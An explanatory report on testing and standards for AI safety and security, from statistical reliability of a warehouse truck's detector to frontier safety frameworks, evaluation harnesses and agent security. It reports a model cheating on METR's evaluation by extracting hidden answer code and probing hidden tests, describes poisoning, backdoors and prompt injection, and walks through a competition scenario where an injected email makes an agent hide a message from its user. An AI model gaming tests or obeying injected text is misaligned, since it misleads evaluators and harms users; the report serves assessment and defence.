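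Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so a million miles could be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes works only if a crash of a driverless car is about as likely to kill someone as a crash of an ordinary car. A car that rarely crashes could still have a high death rate if it sometimes fails to detect pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect. The million-mile estimate also assumes a test without any crashes, but Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

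### Simulation and prior evidence

Simulation can produce test hours much faster than testing in a warehouse. A thousand computers that each simulate the truck at 100 times its real speed would complete 3 × 10⁸ hours in about four months. TR 5469 recommends simulation for other reasons too. Engineers can stage scenes that would be too dangerous with real people and inject faults that are hard to produce in hardware. They also know exactly where every simulated person stands, so nobody has to label the images.

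But simulated hours are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulation resembles the warehouse. If its programmers left out the glare from a newly polished floor, the truck could complete every simulated hour safely and then hit someone when sunlight reflects off the real floor. TR 5469 therefore calls for engineers to validate the simulator itself, for example by running the same scenes in the simulator and on a test track. These comparisons can confirm that the simulator handles familiar scenes well, but to show that it omits no danger that arises once in 100 million hours, engineers would need about as many real hours as the simulation was supposed to save.

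Engineers can also make rare events more frequent in the test, for instance by having a worker fall in front of the truck in every tenth run, and then correct the result for this. This considerably reduces the hours of testing needed, but the engineers have to know how often workers really fall.

Evidence from before the test can also help. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that combining operational tests with other forms of verification may let assessors validate a higher level of reliability. Suppose an analysis of the design justifies 90 per cent confidence that a component has no dangerous fault, and that any fault would cause at least 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. By Bayes' rule, about 75 million failure-free hours would then raise the confidence to 95 per cent. That is a quarter of the original 300 million, but still about 8,500 years. If the analysis alone justified 95 per cent, no test would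 be necessary. The case for safety therefore depends almost entirely on the analysis. For a short program that an engineer can check line by line, 90 per cent may be reasonable. It is hard to justify for a network that detects people, since such networks are known to make mistakes.

### A monitor that forces a safe state

A more practical approach is to stop relying on the network for safety. Egawa and Mariani describe three designs from TR 5469: a conventional back-up that takes over when a detector signals danger, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within fixed limits, and a vote among several AI components.

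The truck could have a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead. If that distance is shorter than the truck's stopping distance, a simple circuit cuts the power and applies the brakes. This rule is short enough to specify completely, so engineers can build the scanner's safety function to existing standards. The network then moves from usage level A1 to level C, because its mistakes affect only how often the safety function has to stop the truck.

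Suppose the network fails to stop the truck for a person once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner misses one person in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is below the truck's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. It is also feasible to test the two separately. Supporting the network's figure takes 3,000 failure-free hours, and supporting the scanner's takes 30,000 successful stops in front of a dummy, or 500 hours at one stop a minute. A direct test of the combined rate would take 3 × 10⁷ hours, or about 3,400 years.

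Suppose that one in a hundred of the network's failures involves a worker who leans into the aisle from a raised platform. The network's training data includes few such people, and the scanner's beam passes underneath them. If both always fail in these cases, the combined rate is about 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 100 times the rate calculated for independent failures and too high even for level 1. The 30,000 trials with a standing dummy would not reveal this problem. Even if only one in a thousand of the network's failures had such a shared cause, the combined rate would be 11 times the original estimate.

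The engineers need to know how often the scanner fails when the network has failed. Measuring this directly would require about 30,000 real network failures. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 3 × 10⁷ hours, as long as the direct test.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft that carry several versions of the same program, each written by a different team. If each of three versions fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour and the failures are independent, two will fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. The true rate could be 10⁻⁵ an hour, and a year of testing would probably not reveal the difference. They also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

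Monitors are still worth having, but the case for them depends more on engineering judgement than on multiplying failure probabilities. A laser scanner and a camera have different physical weaknesses, and an engineer can list what would defeat both, such as a person above the beam or a loss of power, and address each one. A second scanner at chest height, for example, would detect the leaning worker. It is much harder to list what would defeat two neural networks. TR 5469 recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors for redundant AI components, which should reduce the number of shared causes of failure but doesn't show how many remain.

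A monitor also needs a safe state that the machine can reach in time. If a loaded truck takes three metres to stop, a scanner that reacts at two metres is too late. If engineers set the limit at ten metres, the truck will stop for every shelf, and TR 5469 warns that such strict limits can cancel the benefit of using AI. On a motorway, braking hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash, so the monitor would have to tell a bag from a child, which a simple distance rule cannot do. Some vehicles hand control to a person in these situations, but this creates other problems.

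### Robustness when conditions change

Every figure so far depends on the machine working under the test conditions. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires more of high-risk systems, which must perform consistently throughout their lives and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its environment. The article lists redundancy, including back-up and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must guard against feedback loops in which its biased outputs distort its later training.

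The Act sets no threshold for robustness, and the future European standards may not set one either. The JRC warns that the standards may be unable to specify how to measure robustness for every system. The major European drafts that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 included separate ones on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. None of the major drafts had robustness in its title, although a standard with another title may cover it.

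The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. Suppose engineers want to know whether the truck's network still detects people when the light changes by up to 20 per cent. In a statistical test, they would take 1,000 images, try 50 random brightness levels within that range for each, and report how often the result changed. With a formal method, which the second part covers, they would try to prove that no brightness level within the range changes the result for a given image. In an empirical test, they would run the truck under different lamps and have people judge its behaviour.

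A proof is the strongest of these results, but it covers only the images and changes that the engineers chose, and TR 5469 notes that such methods are hard to scale to large networks. Stability is also different from correctness. A network that reports "no person" for every image would pass a stability test perfectly. (Changes that an attacker designs to mislead a network are a matter for security tests.)

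Even a thorough test measures performance only under the conditions at the time. TR 5469 uses the term "data drift" when the inputs in use move away from those in training, for example because of the seasons or a new sensor. Suppose the truck's network misses one person in 10,000 in ordinary clothes, but one in 100 in hooded winter coats. If 1 per cent of the people in the test images wear such coats, the overall miss rate is about one in 5,000. In January, when 60 per cent of the workers wear them, the miss rate rises to about one in 170, even though the software is the same and the test result was correct at the time.

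In concept drift, the right answer changes while the inputs look the same. For example, the warehouse might raise the trucks' speed from 1.5 to 2 metres a second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would become nearly 80 per cent longer, and a worker at a distance the network learned to treat as safe could now be in danger.

Engineers can install a detector that compares incoming images with the training data and slows the truck when they differ too much. They cannot rely on the network's confidence alone, because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. They can also retrain the network with pictures of winter coats, but the new version has different parameters, so the old version's failure-free hours no longer count directly as evidence for it. If the supplier retrains once a year, 100 trucks in continuous use collect about 876,000 hours on each version.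 Without a single failure, those hours support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is level 1, but the truck's stopping function needs level 2.

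## Safety of general-purpose models

The engineers of the warehouse truck could list its hazards because they knew what the truck was for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same, because the model may run the office agent, mark school essays and answer a stranger's questions about growing viruses, and the developer learns of most uses only after release. There is also often no safe state to put the model into, as there is when a scanner stops the truck before it reaches a worker. If a model explains a laboratory technique to someone who wants to make a weapon, the harm may come a year later in another country, and a student may have received the same explanation.

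Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that international risk management standards usually have an organisation consider a system's intended purpose and surroundings before it assesses the risks. It is unclear how to do this for a model that isn't tied to one application. A developer's internal use of its model does have a definite context. The developer can learn about other uses from customer contracts and monitoring, but monitoring only starts once the model is in use.

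### From a named risk to a capability threshold

Developers of the most capable models start with a possible catastrophe and ask what a model would have to be able to do to make it more likely. That ability becomes a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs particular safeguards. The companies set out these thresholds and safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, still used that version in June 2026 to judge a new OpenAI model.

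OpenAI first selects the risks, which, according to Ziosi and colleagues, must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that the model adds to the existing danger. A biological weapon made with a model's help could meet all these conditions, but a supplier's entry deleted by mistake would not, because the harm is small and the company can restore the entry.

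The framework then sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI tests the model against this description. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them during development as well. Typical safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking misuse with filters, which attackers will try to get around, and releasing the model in stages. An internal safety group reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

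The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice follows much the same sequence. It applies to models with what the AI Act calls systemic risk, and every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, define tiers of risk in advance, justify their decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, and report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. In the terms used for the invoice reader, the code requires an acceptance criterion but lets the developer write it, including where the tiers lie.

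### How developers' frameworks compare with risk management standards

Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the risk management standards of ISO and IEC.

| Step | ISO and IEC standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | A procedure for finding risks, including the limits of what the organisation knows | Usually a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
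| Set criteria | Severity and likelihood, with a method for measuring both | Capability thresholds, mostly in words and often without stated reasons |
| Analyse | Several techniques, which lead to an estimate of the risk | Mainly tests of the model; early warning signs can trigger deeper tests |
| Evaluate | Comparison with the criteria, before and after safeguards | A direct link to actions such as stopping development; few compare before and after |
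| Treat | A plan, a check that it works and a decision on the remaining risk | Specific safeguards for AI, with little on how to carry them out |
| Report incidents | Not covered explicitly in the general standards | Covered in some frameworks |

The frameworks also provide for outside testing more often than the standards do. Some developers test a model with extra software so that the results reflect what customers could build with it. On the whole, a developer could apply a framework immediately, while the standards are better at requiring reasons for each decision.

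The most serious gap in the frameworks is between the capability that tests measure and the risk that results. In an illustrative case, a model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If 100 people a year make an attempt, the model adds about one successful attack every ten years. If 10,000 people do, it adds ten a year. A test of the model gives the same result in both cases, although the risk differs by a factor of 100. The frameworks also rarely state how likely or severe the harms they cover are, so it is unclear whether a given level for cyberattacks represents as much risk as the same level for biology.

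Aviation authorities set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures of fewer than one in a billion flight hours. They know how many hours aircraft fly and how many crash, but nobody has comparable data on attempts to make biological weapons. A verbal threshold is therefore reasonable for biological weapons, since an invented probability would only look more precise. The developer could still state its assumptions about how many people might try to make them and how much harm they could do, so that others could challenge those assumptions.

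### Standards in preparation

James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI, who co-wrote that comparison, now works on two projects at the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42. He is the editor of ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming of language models, and leads preliminary work on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail.

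ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a planned technical specification. Its scope, as given in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, covers systems that take a text prompt and return text, and includes safety as part of their quality. As worded, it excludes image generators and probably also the office agent, whose most important outputs are actions. The specification is meant to provide requirements and guidance for testing such text systems and for interpreting and documenting the results. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered the proposal at a meeting there in April 2026, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported. In June, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project, though a working group had prepared a draft.

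The preliminary work on safety is at an even earlier stage. Committees use preliminary items to explore subjects that are not yet ready for a formal project, so the work might not lead to a standard.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft testing guidance known as AI 800-2. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. It notes that benchmarks work best on structured tasks with answers a program can check, and less well when people are part of what is being tested.

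OpenAI's biological threshold, however, depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does with the model than without it. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a first public draft on measuring uplift, Special Publication 2400-801. The agency's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites comments until 22 February.

### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

In an uplift study, researchers give a model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group and compare how the groups perform. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools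 blocked.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model how a specialist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and told the participants what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what they could contribute without those safeguards.

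The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6 per cent, this interval corresponds to a rate with models of between 1.6 and 17 per cent. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that models greatly lowered or raised the success rate.

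The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard might require a developer to show that its model does not double novices' success rate. If the true rate is 6.6 per cent in both groups, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance that the interval for the ratio of the two rates stays below 2. That is about six times as many people as took part in this trial, the largest of its kind.

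Easier tasks give more data. In the cell culture task, 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on each step except the last one in DNA assembly, a task in which the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. The weakness of measuring steps is that progress on early ones matters only if it leads to success at the end. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial to pool the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

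The result is also hard to apply to a real attacker. A real attack would be harder in that the attacker would need to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. But 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and a more practised user might get more help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

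Such trials are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 when the participants had two weeks left, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. A standard could hardly require a new trial for every version of a model. Developers need quicker tests between trials, but those tests indicate uplift only if models that score higher also help real people more. The models in this trial were chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but they helped novices modestly at most.

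### How the scoring of cheating changes a result

METR's time horizon is a quicker test, of how long a task an AI agent can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

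When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR usually counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

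An invented example shows how a few runs can have such an effect. An agent solves eight of ten one-hour tasks but only two of ten 16-hour tasks, and it cheats on three of the other eight 16-hour tasks. The fitted horizon is 4 hours if testers count those three as failures, 5.3 hours if they leave them out, and 16 hours if they count them as successes. How testers count cheating matters most when it is concentrated in the longest tasks, because there are usually few of them and they largely determine where the curve crosses one half.

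None of the three rules suits every purpose. If an agent finds the answer in hidden code, counting this as a success overstates its programming ability, because it has not shown that it can write the program. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the agent might have solved the task if it had been unable to cheat. An underestimate is the safer mistake for a company choosing a programming tool, but the more dangerous one in a test of dangerous capabilities, because it makes the model look further from the threshold than it is.

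METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it was an expert judgement that relied little on the test designed to measure the ability.

### How the harness changes a result

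The harness around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

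*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

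The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort levels. At max effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 percentage points. The effort setting has a large effect with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter, where the model is already close to the maximum score. Near that maximum, the benchmark can't measure how much more capable the model is, or whether its successor is better.

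OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a similar effect.

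Comparisons between models are less reliable when the harnesses differ. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. Those figures make Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but it was only about eight times Sol's when both used the Standard harness.

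Astra's score of 62.7 per cent measures how few actions it needed compared with people, not the share of games it solved. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public set.

### What a standard has to fix

A test of dangerous capabilities involves the same choices as ARC-AGI-3, though ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test. If the threshold on such a test were 80 per cent, a developer could put the same model above or below it by choosing the harness. A standard therefore has to settle at least the following points before testing begins.

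| Choice | What the standard has to fix |
|---|---|
| Harness | The tools, memory and instructions available to the model |
| Effort | The reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the spending limit |
| Scoring | The measure, and how to treat cheating |
| Model version | The exact version, which safeguards are on, and which changes require a new test |
| Uncertainty | How to calculate the interval, and which end of it to compare with the threshold |

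The choice of harness and effort should depend on the purpose of the test. A company that advertises a model wants a high score, but a company that has to show its model is below a danger threshold benefits from a low one. It could get a low score simply by using a poor harness or a low effort setting. A safety standard would therefore need to require a harness at least as good as those that skilled users can be expected to build. (A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which no choice of harness rules out.)

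An old test result may not fully apply to a new version of a model. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers use similar models as a reference when deciding what to test. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically assessing how the differences could affect the hazards. A standard for AI models could adopt that rule, but it would also have to distinguish a model from its safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

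Evaluation reports should define the uncertainty in a result as well as quantify it. NIST's publication AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026). If a model answers the same 170 of 200 questions correctly every time, its accuracy on that set is exactly 85 per cent. If the 200 questions are a random sample, the estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions has a 95 per cent interval from about 80 to 90 per cent. Dangerous requests will come from the wider population, so a safety standard should require the interval for that population.

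The drafters must then decide which part of the interval counts. If a standard required models to stay below a time horizon of 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on METR's usual estimate of 11.3 hours but fail on the interval's upper end of 40 hours. A rule based on the upper end is more cautious and gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, since a small test leaves a wide interval. It would also hold back some harmless models for lack of data. In the laboratory trial, a limit of twice the normal success rate would have held the models back, because the upper end of the interval was 2.62 times that rate, even though fewer people succeeded with the models than without them.

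## Security against attackers

Someone who wants the office agent's supplier list could break into the company's server or go through the agent itself. An AI system gives an attacker at least five targets: its training data, weights, instructions, tools and outputs. The model learns from the training data, and this training produces the weights, which are numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. The instructions include the developer's standing orders as well as the manager's request. The tools, such as email, let the agent act, and people and other programs rely on its outputs.

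### The main kinds of attack

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or with a ready-made model that the developer builds on. If customers' corrections are used to train the next version of the invoice reader, false corrections could train it to misread the totals on one firm's invoices. It would still read other firms' invoices correctly, so it could pass the test of 2,000 invoices. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

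Other attackers change the model's input rather than the model itself. The draft European standard prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. For the warehouse truck, this might be a pattern on a jacket that makes the network fail to detect the person wearing it.

Extraction attacks take information out of the system. Some reveal facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record. Others copy the model, either by stealing its weights or by sending it many questions and studying the answers. The second method requires no break-in because customers are allowed to question the model.

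Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types instructions to the system, or indirect, where the attacker places them in a document, email or web page that the system reads later. The email with white text that the office agent received is an example of indirect injection.

### What ordinary security standards leave out

Ordinary information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 cover matters like passwords, access rights, encryption and software updates. The servers that run an AI system need all of these controls, but the hostile email could succeed even if every one of them worked perfectly. The mail server accepts a correctly addressed message, the agent logs in with its own password, and it sends the list through a channel it is allowed to use. The access controls can check whether the agent may send email, but not whether the manager wanted this email sent.

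*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, describes the vulnerabilities of AI systems as more dependent on context, more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so they can be difficult to mitigate even after they are found.

### Four documents on AI security

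The NIST draft, known as the Cyber AI Profile, is one of four recent documents that address this gap. The others are ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282).

| Document | Meant for | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
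| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that supply or run AI systems in real use | Baseline requirements under 13 principles | Adopted in December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Suppliers of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | Measures, tests and acceptance criteria | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Guidance on threats and how to mitigate them | Published in October 2026 |
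| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation that uses AI or faces attackers who do | Voluntary priorities for a security programme | Preliminary draft; NIST was still reviewing comments in November 2026 |

ETSI's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. They include evaluating threats, securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. For each principle, the standard indicates who in the supply chain is mainly responsible, which matters for the office agent because one company may train the model, another build the harness and a third run the agent. Principle 9 calls for "appropriate testing and evaluation", which is too vague for a laboratory to issue a pass or a fail. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing a system against the standard. ETSI (2026) has announced a technical report that will apply the principles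 to generative AI.

The European draft prEN 18282 is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, altered inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and "control" the problem. Here "control" means limiting the consequences of an attack, not people's ability to direct and stop a system. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It has separate clauses on acceptance criteria and on what testers should assume the attacker knows.

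The draft also lets suppliers replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another one if they justify the choice in their documentation, so an assessor will sometimes have to judge an argument instead of a measurement. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and its measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks. A catalogue entry from mid-2026 gave January 2027 as the planned publication date. Even after publication, the presumption of conformity would depend on a reference in the Official Journal.

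ISO/IEC 27090 is an International Standard, but its stated aim is to inform organisations about threats and how to detect and mitigate them. A supplier could follow its advice without showing that a particular model resists any of those threats. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a specialist's web page, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page of advice. The page criticises the standard for concentrating on outside attackers and largely ignoring insiders, who may be best placed to poison training data or copy weights.

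NIST's profile applies the outcomes in its existing Cybersecurity Framework, such as protecting systems and recovering from incidents, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns attacks on AI itself. Participants at a January 2026 workshop asked for consistent terms and specific, risk-based guidance, and worried about how stable the profile would be over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. On the project page, NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile* and mentions three more working sessions in April and May, but only the first draft is available there.

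NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. It plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. The overlays may be more useful to an assessor than the profile, because they concern individual controls.

### Protecting model weights

Theft of the weights may be the most damaging attack for the developer of an advanced model, because the developer cannot disable a stolen copy. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

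In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level specifies the attackers that the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in their standard operations |
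| 5 | The most capable of these institutions, in their top-priority operations |

The scale is useful because calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. But the higher levels are very hard to test. A developer can hire professional hackers to attempt a break-in and ask a trusted employee to act as a malicious insider, but it can't test its defenses against a foreign intelligence service's top-priority operation. A claim to level 5 therefore has to rely on analysis of the design, much like the claim that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours.

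Existing standards provide only part of what such an analysis needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and several from NIST, with conditions in data centres used to train the most advanced models. It concluded that most of the standards' controls remain useful but were not designed for AI training.

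One gap is in monitoring network traffic. Security teams usually guard the boundary of a data centre and inspect what crosses it, but most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips inside. Ordinary monitoring may be unable to handle the volume of this traffic, and the chips' own network has no points at which to inspect it. Another gap is in protecting checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a crash. If a developer guards the finished weights but keeps a recent checkpoint in ordinary storage, a thief can steal nearly the same model from there.

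The analysis also points to the small network that administrators use to manage the machines, because an intruder there may be able to spread to the whole cluster. It recommends isolating that network, treating checkpoint storage as highly privileged, and writing an AI overlay for NIST's strictest set of controls. These proposals are sensible, but they cover only single-owner data centres used for training. Once a model goes on sale, its developer also has to protect the copies that answer customers' requests, possibly in other companies' data centres.

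### Identity and permissions for agents

An agent needs a different kind of protection, because an attacker who hijacks it can use its permissions. If an office agent logs in with a manager's account, it can do everything she can, and the log records its actions under her name. If the agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer permissions, tell its actions from hers, and revoke its access without locking her out.

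In February 2026, NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to prepare for standards on agents. As part of the initiative, its AI centre planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors on the obstacles to using agents, according to *NIST AI Agent Standards*, a note by the law firm Pillsbury. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

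NIST's concept paper consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. An identity that expires when the task ends is of little use to someone who steals it a day later, but investigators may have to connect hundreds of short-lived identities to reconstruct what one agent did over a month.

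According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST intends to adapt existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, which already let people give one online service limited access to another. The project would also examine logs that trace each action to the agent and then to the person who gave it permission. NIST (2026) accepted comments on the paper until 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk planned for November.

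Better identities would limit the damage from a hijacked agent and help investigators afterwards, but they wouldn't stop the hijacking, because the agent that forwards the supplier list is the genuine one, with a valid key and permission to send email. Testers have to attack an agent to find out how easily someone can turn it against its user.

### A competition to hijack 13 models

One large test of this kind was a public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants hijacked every model at least once. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, which offered prizes worth $40,000. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models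 were among those tested, helped write the paper, but participants saw only random labels in place of the models' names.

The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario gave the agent an innocent task and let the attacker write part of what the agent would read. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

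In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then judged whether the agent's reply to the user concealed what had happened, with scores from 0 to 10 and a pass mark of 7. The organisers based this mark on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and they found one in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more secure. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and the attack success rate against it was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant.

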